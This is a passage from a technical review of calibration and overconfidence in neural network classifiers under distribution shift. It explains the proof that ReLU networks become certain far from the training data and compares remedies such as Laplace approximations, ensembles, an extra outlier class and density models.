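| YOLO, simulation to reality | 0.448 | 0.035 | 0.642 |

A temperature can only correct the calibration error that exists on the data used to fit it. The lidar network and most of the encoders had little error on that data, so the fitted temperature changed little and the error caused by the shift remained. The terrain network had a large error in simulation and almost the same error in reality, so the correction transferred. YOLO's scored pixels in reality were so unlike those in simulation that the correction no longer applied. How much of the error was present before the shift mattered more than whether the shift was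 natural or artificial.

Overconfidence under strong shift also appears in both natural and artificial tests, but the artificial ones can exaggerate it. Lehmann and colleagues report that satellite encoders lost roughly 15 to 20 per cent of their performance on a benchmark of real changes in region, sensor and season. In their own experiments, severity-3 cloud cut mean accuracy from 0.84 to 0.34. Severity-3 motion blur came closest to the real loss, with an accuracy of 0.66 and a mean ECE of 0.17 for satellite encoders and 0.07 for photograph encoders. These ECE figures are probably more realistic for an ordinary change of region or sensor than the 0.40 and 0.24 under cloud, although the real benchmark did not measure calibration. Natural shifts also vary in strength: in the driving study, a move to India raised ECE to a few hundredths, while bad weather and darkness raised it to about 0.2.

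The rankings are less consistent across datasets and corruptions than the overall pattern. Snow and fog swapped ranks between two lidar datasets, even with the same network and the same kinds of simulated fault, and Swin-Tiny's large lead under cloud disappeared under blur. A result for one sensor or corruption is therefore weak evidence about which network to choose for another.

Absolute ECE values are not comparable between these domains either, because some studies average over pixels and others over lidar points, whole images or medical labels. An average over pixels gives most weight to large areas such as road and sky. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels, so a segmenter could be badly overconfident about pedestrians and still have a low ECE.

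## Why ReLU classifiers become certain far from the training data

Overconfidence under strong shift appeared in lidar scans and satellite images as well as in the original benchmarks. A common explanation is a property of ReLU networks. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes such a network assign one class a probability close to 1. The short proof also shows why the result is only loosely connected to blurred or noisy photographs.

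### A patchwork of linear functions

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the result is positive, the unit passes it on and is "on". Otherwise it outputs zero and is "off". Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network contains only weighted sums of weighted sums, which collapse into a single formula:

$$f(x) = Vx + c, \qquad V = W_{L+1}\,\Sigma_L W_L \cdots \Sigma_1 W_1$$

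Here $x$ is the list of input values, $f(x)$ the list of logits, and $W_1$ to $W_{L+1}$ the weight matrices of the layers. Each $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The matrix $V$ has one row per class, and $c$ contains the constants. Such a function is affine, meaning linear apart from a constant.

Different inputs switch on different units, so $V$ and $c$ vary across the input space. A first-layer unit is on wherever its sum is positive, which is one side of a flat boundary. Among inputs with the same first-layer states, the second-layer sums are also affine, so their boundaries are flat too, and the same holds for every later layer. Each region of inputs that share all their on/off states is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit. This makes the region convex, meaning that the straight line between any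 two of its points stays inside it. There are finitely many regions because $N$ units have at most $2^N$ combinations of on and off.

A hypothetical network has one input $x$, two classes, A and B, and two hidden units that output $\max(0, x-1)$ and $\max(0, x-4)$. The logit of A is 0.4 times the sum of these outputs, and the logit of B is always 0. The network therefore has three linear regions, with boundaries at $x=1$ and $x=4$.

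| Region | Units that are on | Logit of A minus logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ below 1 | none | $0$ |
| $x$ from 1 to 4 | the first | $0.4x - 0.4$ |
| $x$ above 4 | both | $0.8x - 2$ |

If all the training data lay between 0 and 6, the last formula would still apply at 60 and at 6,000, because no later boundary changes it. Training could not have corrected the formula at those points, because it included no examples there.

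Convolutional, residual, average-pooling and max-pooling layers fit the same description, and so do leaky ReLU units, which pass on a small fraction of a negative sum instead of zero. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) uses the same list of layers to define a ReLU network. Batch normalisation also fits, because at test time it only multiplies and shifts its inputs by fixed numbers. The theorem therefore covers standard ResNets, including the plain ones in the 2019 comparison.

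### The proof in three steps

The theorem states that for almost any input $x$ there is a class $k$ whose probability tends to 1 as the scaling factor $a$ grows:

$$\lim_{a \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(ax)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(ax)}} = 1$$

**The input ends up in one region.** As $a$ grows, $ax$ moves away from the origin in a straight line. The line cannot return to a region it has left, because each region is convex, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) calls this last region an "outer linear region".

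**The gaps between logits grow in proportion to $a$.** In the last region, $V$ and $c$ no longer change. Let $v_j$ be the row of $V$ for class $j$, and let $k$ be the class with the largest value of $v_j \cdot x$. The logit of $k$ exceeds that of any other class $j$ by

$$a\,g_j + (c_k - c_j), \qquad g_j = (v_k - v_j)\cdot x > 0.$$

The second term is constant, so the first dominates once $a$ is large enough.

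**The softmax turns growing gaps into certainty.** Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_k(ax)}$ gives the probability of class $k$:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-a g_j - (c_k - c_j)}}$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks towards 0, so $p_k$ tends to 1. The gaps grow only linearly, but the remaining doubt shrinks exponentially.

The theorem requires only that no region's matrix $V$ have two identical rows. If two classes have the same row, the gap between their logits is constant throughout the region. The invented network violates this condition for $x$ below 1, where both rows are zero. Multiplying $x = -1$ by any positive number leaves it in that region, so the confidence stays at 0.5. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, because a normally trained network is unlikely to violate it unless its output is constant. Even when a network does violate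 it, the theorem fails to cover only the inputs that end up in the affected region when scaled up. Identical rows are also harmless if a third class has a higher logit than both of the classes they belong to.

The words "almost any" exclude exact ties. Even when two rows differ, some inputs give $v_k \cdot x = v_j \cdot x$, and the gap then stops growing. These inputs lie on a flat slice through the origin, such as a line in a plane. There are finitely many slices, with zero total volume, so a randomly drawn input lands on one with probability zero.

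### Why a temperature only delays certainty

In the invented network, scaling the input $x = 1$ by $a$ gives $a$, and the logit difference is $0.8a - 2$ once $a$ passes 4. The table shows the confidence with and without a temperature of 2.

| Scaling factor $a$ | Logit difference | Confidence | Confidence with $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.9975 | 0.95 |
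| 20 | 14 | above 0.999999 | 0.999 |

The temperature halves the logit difference, but the difference still grows without limit. Confidence reaches 99.9 per cent at $a \approx 11$ without the temperature and at $a \approx 20$ with it. With a temperature of 12, which the rescue robot's terrain network needed, confidence would reach that level at $a \approx 106$.

Hein and colleagues draw the same conclusion about temperature scaling in general. Rejecting predictions with low confidence does not help either, because inputs far from the training data receive the highest confidence. Hein and colleagues argue that only a change to the architecture can remove the effect.

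### How much scaling real networks need

The theorem guarantees that a large enough factor exists but not that it is small. To measure it, Hein and colleagues trained a LeNet on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They then generated noise images, with pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and searched for the smallest factor of at least 1 that brought confidence to 99.9 per cent. The table gives the median factor over 10,000 trials.

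Scaling an image usually pushes some of its values above 1, outside the valid range. The researchers therefore also clipped the scaled images back to that range and counted how many the classifier still labelled with more than 95 per cent confidence.

| Training data | Median scaling factor | Share above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
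| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The factors differ almost twentyfold, so "far away" has no common meaning across networks. A factor of 1.5 is hardly far at all.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so the results for clipped images in the last column do not follow from it. At each dataset's median factor, clipping sets about 88 per cent of pixel values to their maximum for CIFAR-10 and about 96 per cent for SVHN. The resulting images are nearly white with scattered dark or coloured specks. Real networks can be almost certain about meaningless images even within the valid pixel range, but a camera is unlikely to produce many like these.

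The same networks were less confident on less extreme noise, which Hein and colleagues made by blurring both random noise and shuffled training images, then stretching their contrast to fill the valid range.

| Training data | Mean confidence on test images | Mean confidence on blurred noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 |

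A confidence of 0.825 on noise is still much too high, but it is lower than on real test images. An algorithm then searched for higher confidence by changing each pixel of the noise by up to 0.3, and it raised mean confidence to 1.000, to three decimals, for all four networks. The valid range therefore contains many images on which these networks are nearly certain for no good reason, although ordinary noise seldom produces the worst of them.

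The argument about convex regions also applies to lines that don't pass through the origin. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, created far-away inputs both by scaling noise images and by moving them 10,000 units in a random direction. They set a confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of ordinary test images and counted how many far-away inputs passed it. For standard networks on five datasets, between 99.4 and 100 per cent passed with either method.

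### Why corrupted photographs are not far away in this sense

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. An image whose brightest value is 0.8 can be scaled up by a factor of at most 1.25 before it leaves that range. Two 32-by-32 colour images are at most about 55 units apart, because each of the 3,072 values can differ by at most 1 and $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. The random-direction test covered about 180 times that distance.

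Some corruptions move an image towards the origin rather than away from it. Many networks subtract the average pixel value from their inputs, which places a plain grey image near the origin. Lowering the contrast brings an image closer to plain grey, and fog often has a similar effect.

A ReLU network without constants makes the distinction precise. In such a network,

$$f(ax) = a\,f(x) \quad \text{for every } a > 0,$$

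so the logits depend separately on the length of the input and on its direction. Scaling changes only the length, and the logits grow. Blur or noise also changes the direction, and the network may respond less strongly to the new one, in which case the logits shrink and confidence falls.

Experiments in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) suggest that as inputs shift further from the training data, a network's predictions generally move closer to the best prediction it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, or 10 per cent per class on CIFAR-10. Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them under artificial and natural shifts, including CIFAR-10-C, drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and reviews by new groups of customers.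 They measured the size of each shift by how easily a simple model could learn to tell shifted inputs from training inputs.

Kang and colleagues traced the effect through the layers of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, the weighted sums in the later layers shrank. The features of a shifted image overlapped less with the directions that the weights amplify most, so less of the signal reached the output. The bias terms did not shrink, and on their own they produced predictions close to each class's share of the training data. The researchers found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

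This does not contradict Hein and colleagues' theorem, although the supporting theory also concerns ReLU networks. In their theory, Kang and colleagues limit the length of the input to 1, whereas Hein and colleagues let it grow without bound.

Predictions do not always drift towards the class shares. When Kang and colleagues deliberately altered digits to make the network misclassify them, predictions moved away from the class shares and the features became larger. The same happened when they added impulse noise to photographs of faces and used a network to estimate the person's age. They suspect that the network treated the rough texture as wrinkles, since its age estimates rose with the noise. The evidence from customer reviews is also weaker than it looks, because they strengthened the shift by keeping only reviews that the network had misclassified, and wrong predictions tend to have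 lower confidence even without any shift.

The drift can also stop well before it reaches the class shares. Under the strongest sensor noise, the satellite encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested were almost always wrong, but their average confidence was still around 0.8, judging by their ECE.

### What the theorem explains about the benchmarks

These results fit the usual pattern in the benchmarks, where confidence falls under corruption but accuracy falls faster. The theorem instead describes confidence rising towards complete certainty.

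The theorem also concerns confidence, not ECE. A prediction made with near certainty far from the training data may be right. For example, if a network has learned that large tumours are more often malignant, near certainty about a tumour twice as large as any in its training data could be reasonable.

The theorem cannot explain some differences in calibration under corruption. A network with temperature scaling approaches the same confidence far from the training data as one without it, but in the 2019 comparison it was much better calibrated on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

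In the second comparison, Rashid and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same methods. One method, Outlier Exposure, trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees unrelated images. It failed the far-away test on CIFAR-10, where 100 per cent of the inputs passed the threshold, but on CIFAR-10-C it tied for the lowest ECE with a version that added the same training to a finished network. With the researchers' own method, none of the far-away inputs passed the threshold, but its ECE on the corrupted images was higher than Outlier Exposure's. Passing the far-away test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the best calibration on corrupted photographs.

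The theorem shows that neither the softmax nor the architecture of a standard ReLU classifier guarantees that it will become less confident as its inputs become less familiar. Any fall in confidence under blur or noise depends on the features the network learned, and may not occur under another corruption. This fits the benchmark results, in which the same network can respond well to one corruption and badly to another.

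### Inputs that really can grow

The theorem is more relevant to data without a natural upper limit, such as laboratory values, prices or elapsed time. Often only one value in such data is extreme, so *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) scaled a single feature and left the others unchanged. Accidentally entering a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms would do the same, multiplying one value by 1,000.

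As before, the input ends up in one region, where each logit changes in proportion to the growing feature, at a rate given by one entry of $V$. Ulmer and Cinà prove that if $V$ contains no zeros, the prediction converges to a fixed output. If the largest logit also grows faster than all the others, the network becomes completely certain in the limit. Further changes to the feature then have almost no effect on the network's uncertainty, so confidence is constant across large areas far from the data.

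Ulmer and Cinà extend the result to ensembles and to networks with a distribution over their weights, whose uncertainty also converges to a fixed level, though not always to complete certainty. If seven members of a ten-member ensemble are certain of one class and three are certain of another, the average probability of the first class is 0.7, however far the input is from the training data. They conclude that such methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. This is right insofar as nothing forces the members to disagree, but when they do, a constant 0.7 would still stand out from the usual confidence of 0.95.

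Predictions can reach their limiting behaviour close enough to the training data to matter in practice. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to models that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a point in time. The time input can grow without limit. In tests on synthetic and real data, the predictions reached their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the observed time points, and a doctor could easily ask for a forecast that far ahead.

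### Other activations and architectures

Many recent networks use smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU and Swish. These only approximate zero for very negative sums and the sum itself for very positive ones, so the network no longer has exact linear regions. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves that a ReLU network becomes linear along any direction, and argues that the same proof works for activations that approach ReLU at large values, including Swish.

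*Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that the ReLU result does not automatically extend to smooth activations. In the paper's measurement, the output of a GELU network grew in both directions, although a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other. This is probably because the network contains units with positive and negative weights, so some are active whichever way the input moves. Far from its training data, a GELU network without normalisation therefore probably behaves much like a ReLU network.

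Unlike ReLU networks, tanh networks have logits that cannot grow forever, because the output of tanh lies between −1 and 1. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the logits settle at a constant in each direction, but this does not ensure sensible confidence. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) tested two-class networks at distances of up to 1,000 and found that average probabilities settled around 0.8 with tanh and 1 with ReLU, whereas a model with no information should give 0.5. The uncertainty estimates of some methods also varied widely between directions.

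Layer normalisation also limits the logits. It rescales the activations for each input separately, so a very large input no longer produces very large activations. Rashid and colleagues note that the outputs of every later layer, including the logits, are then bounded. Batch normalisation does not bound them, because its scale comes from the training data and does not adapt to an unusual input.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in an infinitely wide network trained to convergence with squared error, a single layer normalisation keeps the expected output bounded everywhere. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The same pattern appeared in small networks fitted to simple curves. Outside the range of the data, networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at its edge, while those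 with it levelled off, wherever the layer was placed.

The guarantee depends on how the network was trained. Ziomek and colleagues also show that a network with layer normalisation can have weights that fit the training data perfectly and still allow arbitrarily large outputs. Their results are for regression. In a classifier, even a strict bound on the outputs may not prevent overconfidence, because a logit difference capped at 14 still allows a confidence above 0.999999.

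The evidence does not support crediting layer normalisation, which Vision Transformers and ConvNeXt use, for the better calibration of some newer networks on corrupted images. Kang and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation and with neither, and features shrank under shift in much the same way in all three. Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt's ECE fell under corruption on ImageNet but rose on skin images after fine-tuning, although it used layer normalisation in both cases.

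## Models whose confidence stays bounded far from the training data

Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to a single ReLU network with a softmax output. Researchers have avoided its conclusion by using other units, averaging over many networks, adding an extra class or modelling the density of the data. Some of these methods guarantee that the probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$ far from the training data, while others guarantee only that confidence stays below a limit, which can be as high as 0.999. None of the guarantees covers blurred or noisy photographs, so calibration on those has to be tested separately.

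### Training on noise lowers confidence without a guarantee

Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem through training alone. Half of each training batch consisted of noise images, and the training target for these was an equal probability for every class. In a stronger version, adversarial confidence training, an algorithm first alters each noise image $z$ to make the network as confident as possible. The training loss is

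$$\text{loss on real images} \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\Bigr],$$

where $u$ is the altered image, no pixel of which may change by more than 0.3, and $\lambda$ weights the two parts. The table shows the mean confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Adversarial noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
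| Blurred noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Adversarial training brought confidence on adversarial noise close to the minimum of 0.1, and test error hardly changed. It also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, but had no effect on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images.

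The trained network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies. On CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9 per cent confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, and on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. On MNIST it rose from 1.5 to $3 \times 10^{15}$, a factor no real input would reach. When the researchers clipped the scaled noise images back to the valid pixel range, the network trained on CIFAR-10 gave more than 95 per cent confidence to only 3.4 per cent of the images, compared with 99.9 per cent of them after ordinary training. Image classifiers never receive inputs outside that range, so this improvement may matter more for them than a guarantee about arbitrarily large inputs.

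### Radial basis functions

The logits of a radial basis function (RBF) network depend on the distance between the input and each of the $N$ training examples:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

Each term shrinks at a rate set by $\gamma$ as the input moves away from training example $x_l$. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to 0, so the softmax gives every class nearly the same probability.

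Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training example, and let $A$ be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Two logits can then differ by at most $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. Every class probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ if

$$r^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right).$$

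For example, with ten classes, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $A = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, the distance is 2.6. Making the weights ten times larger raises it only to 3.0, because the distance depends on $A$ only through a logarithm. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.01, with $A$ still at 100, raises it to 26.

This guarantee is strong, but it also applies to ordinary test images. Moving a cat a few pixels to the side can change many pixel values, so a normal photograph may be far from every training image by this measure. A large $\gamma$ makes the network underconfident on such photographs, while a small $\gamma$ leaves it confident far from the training data. The network also needs one term for every training example. Hein and colleagues did not include an RBF network in their experiments, and they describe a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem.

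### Averaging over Gaussian weights

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig kept the ReLU network but gave its weights a Gaussian distribution. They analyse the two-class case, where the predicted probability is the sigmoid of a single logit $z$, $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

If the weights vary only a little, the logit changes roughly in proportion, so its distribution is also close to Gaussian, with some mean $m$ and variance $v$. The average of the sigmoid over this distribution has no exact formula. However, the sigmoid closely resembles the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian, for which the average can be calculated. This gives

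$$\text{average probability} \approx \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

A larger variance therefore moves the probability closer to 0.5 but never past it, so under this approximation the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

Far from the data, the input stays in one linear region, and the logit grows in proportion to the scaling factor $a$ for any given weights. The mean is then roughly $\mu a$, the standard deviation $sa$ and the variance $s^2a^2$. As $a$ grows, the 1 under the square root becomes negligible and $a$ cancels:

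$$\frac{\mu a}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2 a^2/8}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\mu}{s}\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}} \approx 1.6\,\frac{\mu}{s}$$

The invented example below has a mean logit of $0.8a$.

| Scaling factor $a$ | Fixed weights | Standard deviation $0.5a$ | Standard deviation $2a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 20 | above 0.9999 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

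With the smaller spread, the network's confidence remains 0.93 however far away the input is. The larger spread lowers this limit to 0.65, but also lowers confidence at $a = 2$ from 0.83 to 0.64. If the training data lay near $a = 2$, the larger spread would make a well-calibrated network underconfident.

A useful distribution should therefore produce a small variance for familiar inputs and a large one for unfamiliar inputs. The Laplace approximation does this to some extent. In a direction of weight space where the training loss has curvature $h$, the variance of the weights is

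$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{1 + \sigma_0^2 h},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance, a setting the user chooses. With $\sigma_0^2 = 1$, the variance is 0.01 if $h = 99$ and 1 if $h = 0$. Weights that strongly affect the training loss can therefore vary only a little, while weights that do not affect it can vary freely.

Choosing the prior variance is a compromise. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that raising it never increases confidence on any input, including the training data. They chose its value by combining the loss on clean validation images with the entropy on noise images, because clean images alone provide little information about behaviour far from the data.

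They also prove that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to bound confidence. The limit is at most

$$\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\|\mu_w\|}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right),$$

where $\mu_w$ is the vector of mean weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance in any direction. If the weights hardly vary in even one direction, this bound is close to 1 and says little. The proof works for any Gaussian over the weights, whether or not it comes from Bayesian inference.

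The theorem covers two classes, but the researchers also tested networks with more. They multiplied noise images by 2,000 and measured mean confidence.

| Training data | Plain network | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.556 |
| SVHN | 0.987 | 0.275 | 0.624 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.618 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.059 | 0.371 |

The last-layer version worked very well on three datasets but was almost useless on MNIST, where a bound below 1 still allows a confidence of 0.999. Treating all layers helped on MNIST but did worse on the other datasets. It was also much slower, taking 151 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version and 1.2 for the plain network.

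### Why a small ensemble can still be certain

Far enough from the data, almost every setting of the weights gives a probability close to 0 or 1. The average probability is then the share of settings that favour the class. In the invented example with a standard deviation of $0.5a$, this share is 0.945, so the approximate limit of 0.93 is slightly too low.

A deep ensemble averages in the same way but over only a few networks. If all five members of an ensemble are certain, a three-to-two split gives a confidence of 0.6 and full agreement gives 1. Five networks drawn from the Gaussian in the example would all agree about 75 per cent of the time, giving a confidence of 1, whereas averaging over the whole distribution gives 0.945. With the larger spread of $2a$, all five would agree about one time in eight.

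The members of a real ensemble may agree more often than these figures indicate, because they share an architecture and training data and are not random draws from such a Gaussian.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig later measured the confidence of ensembles on noise images. They did not scale these images, so the pixel values stayed in the normal range.

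| Training data | Single network | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.689 | 0.481 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.647 | 0.739 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.294 | 0.451 |

On MNIST, the ensemble members must have agreed almost every time. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ensemble was more confident on noise than the single network. Because the ensemble averages its members' predictions, at least one member must also have been more confident than the single network. Confidence on noise evidently depends a good deal on the random initialization.

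### Adding infinitely many units

With Gaussian weights, confidence levels off because the mean logit and its standard deviation grow at the same rate. Kristiadi and colleagues later made the standard deviation grow faster by adding infinitely many ReLU units with random weights.

For a single input value $x$, imagine units that switch on at evenly spaced points $c$ to the right of 0. A unit that has switched on outputs $x - c$. If the weights are independent with mean zero, the variances of the units' contributions add up. As the spacing shrinks, their sum approaches

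$$\sigma^2 \int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{\sigma^2 x^3}{3},$$

where $\sigma^2$ sets the overall scale. A mirror image of this arrangement covers negative values, and the method averages the result over all input values.

The variance now grows like $a^3$ and the standard deviation like $a^{1.5}$, while the mean logit still grows like $a$. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{a}$, so confidence approaches 0.5 for two classes. The paper proves a limit of $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$, again using an approximate formula for the average probability.

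Confidence can approach this limit slowly. Adding a variance of $0.01a^3$ to the earlier example with standard deviation $0.5a$ gives a confidence of 0.89 at $a = 10$, 0.76 at $a = 100$ and 0.60 at $a = 1{,}000$.

The added units need no training or storage, because the formula gives their combined variance directly. This variance is close to zero near the origin, where centring and scaling can place the data, and the added units do not change the mean logits. Users can therefore add the extension to an already trained Bayesian network with little overhead.

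On noise scaled by 2,000, the extension lowered the mean confidence of an all-layer Laplace network from 0.634 to 0.275 on SVHN and from 0.645 to 0.299 on CIFAR-10. Both lowered values are still well above the theoretical limit of 0.1, probably because the researchers averaged only ten random predictions per image. If each prediction is certain of a randomly chosen class, the most frequent of the ten classes gets 2.75 of the ten predictions on average, for a confidence of 0.275.

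The basic version has almost no effect near the training data. The researchers therefore added the same kind of variance to the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie far from the training images even if its pixel values are ordinary. For a last-layer Laplace network trained on MNIST, this reduced mean confidence on unscaled noise from 0.957 to 0.151.

### An extra class that dominates far away

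Rashid and colleagues avoid averaging altogether. Their method, PreLoad, adds a class for unfamiliar inputs and ensures that its logit eventually grows faster than the others. Let $G_i(x)$ be the features in the last hidden layer. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of these features, while the extra logit is a weighted sum of their squares:

$$z_{K+1}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, G_i(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0$$

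Suppose a model has one feature $g$, its largest ordinary logit is $2g$, and its extra logit is $0.1g^2 - 5$. At $g = 5$ these logits are 10 and −2.5, so the ordinary class is far more probable than the extra class. At $g = 30$ they are 60 and 85, and nearly all the probability goes to the extra class.

Rashid and colleagues prove that the probability of any ordinary class cannot approach 1 as an input is scaled up, whatever network produces the features. This result alone would still allow the probability to approach 0.999. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class eventually becomes the most probable for almost every input, under a condition similar to the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

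Squaring the features is essential because the logit of an ordinary extra class grows only linearly, so another class's logit may grow faster in some directions. In tests of such a class on scaled noise, an average of 20 per cent of the images passed as familiar for CIFAR-10 and 80 per cent for SVHN, both with an error bar of 20 points over five runs. These figures would be expected if either all or none of the images passed in each run, so the random start probably decided the outcome. With PreLoad, no scaled images passed on any of the five datasets.

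PreLoad needs unrelated images for training, and Rashid and colleagues used 300,000. It also worked well on realistic unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10, an average of 6.0 per cent of these images passed as familiar with PreLoad, compared with 51.1 per cent with the standard network and 11.7 per cent with Outlier Exposure. The ordinary extra class did about as well, at 5.7 per cent, so the squares matter mainly for distant inputs.

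### Modelling the density of the data

Another way to recognise a distant input is to estimate how likely it is under the distribution of the training data. According to Rashid and colleagues, Meinke and Hein did this in 2020 by training a classifier together with two density models, one for familiar images and one for unrelated ones. If the classes are equally likely for unrelated images, a model of this kind gives

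$$p(y \mid x) = w(x)\,p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - w(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{K},$$

where $p_{\text{net}}$ is the classifier's own probability and $w(x)$ is the estimated probability that the image is a familiar one. If $w(x)$ is 0.01 and the classifier gives one of ten classes 0.99, the final confidence is only 0.109. Confidence approaches $1/K$ far from the data, provided that the density of familiar images falls faster than the density of unrelated ones.

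Meinke and Hein's method requires modeling the density of images, which Rashid and colleagues consider harder than classifying them. Hein and colleagues had decided against this approach because earlier studies found that density models sometimes assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images. Rashid and colleagues report that Meinke and Hein's method performed nearly as well as Outlier Exposure on standard tests with unfamiliar images.

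A simpler alternative fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features of a trained network. In Rashid and colleagues' tests, it rejected all the distant inputs but was much less reliable on realistic ones. For MNIST, 47.7 per cent of unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar, compared with 10.9 per cent for the standard network. The mixture's density is a separate score that leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so it cannot improve their calibration on corrupted images.

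### Whether these methods help on corrupted photographs

The infinite-feature paper provides the most direct test because it compares a last-layer Laplace network with and without the extension on CIFAR-10-C. The signed gaps below come from the mean confidences and accuracies it reports.

| Method | Signed gap, clean | Signed gap, corrupted | Brier score, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | +0.027 | +0.148 | 0.402 |
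| Last-layer Laplace | −0.009 | +0.061 | 0.363 |
| With extension, tuned on clean images | −0.013 | +0.058 | 0.363 |
| With extension, tuned on clean images and noise | −0.084 | −0.021 | 0.363 |

With the Laplace approximation, corruption raised the signed gap by 0.070, compared with 0.121 in the plain network. The extension gives a much stronger guarantee at infinity, but it left the Brier score unchanged and hardly affected how fast the gap rose. Tuning it on noise as well mainly made the network less confident everywhere, including on clean images.

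The paper also reports ECE on the corrupted images: 0.226 for the plain network, 0.080 for Laplace, and 0.079 and 0.095 for the two versions of the extension. These values are probably not comparable with those in other studies. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the paper reports an ECE of 0.139 for the plain network, with an accuracy of 94.3 per cent and a mean confidence of 97.0 per cent. If bins are weighted by size, as is usual, the ECE of such a network cannot exceed 0.087, so the researchers may have weighted them differently.

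PreLoad had a higher ECE than Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10-C, but Rashid and colleagues found that a version fine-tuned from an already trained network was still better calibrated than the standard network. As corruption increased, ECE rose most for the standard network and second most for the network with an ordinary extra class. This may be because corrupted photographs resemble the unrelated images used in training, so the extra class takes probability away from the correct one.

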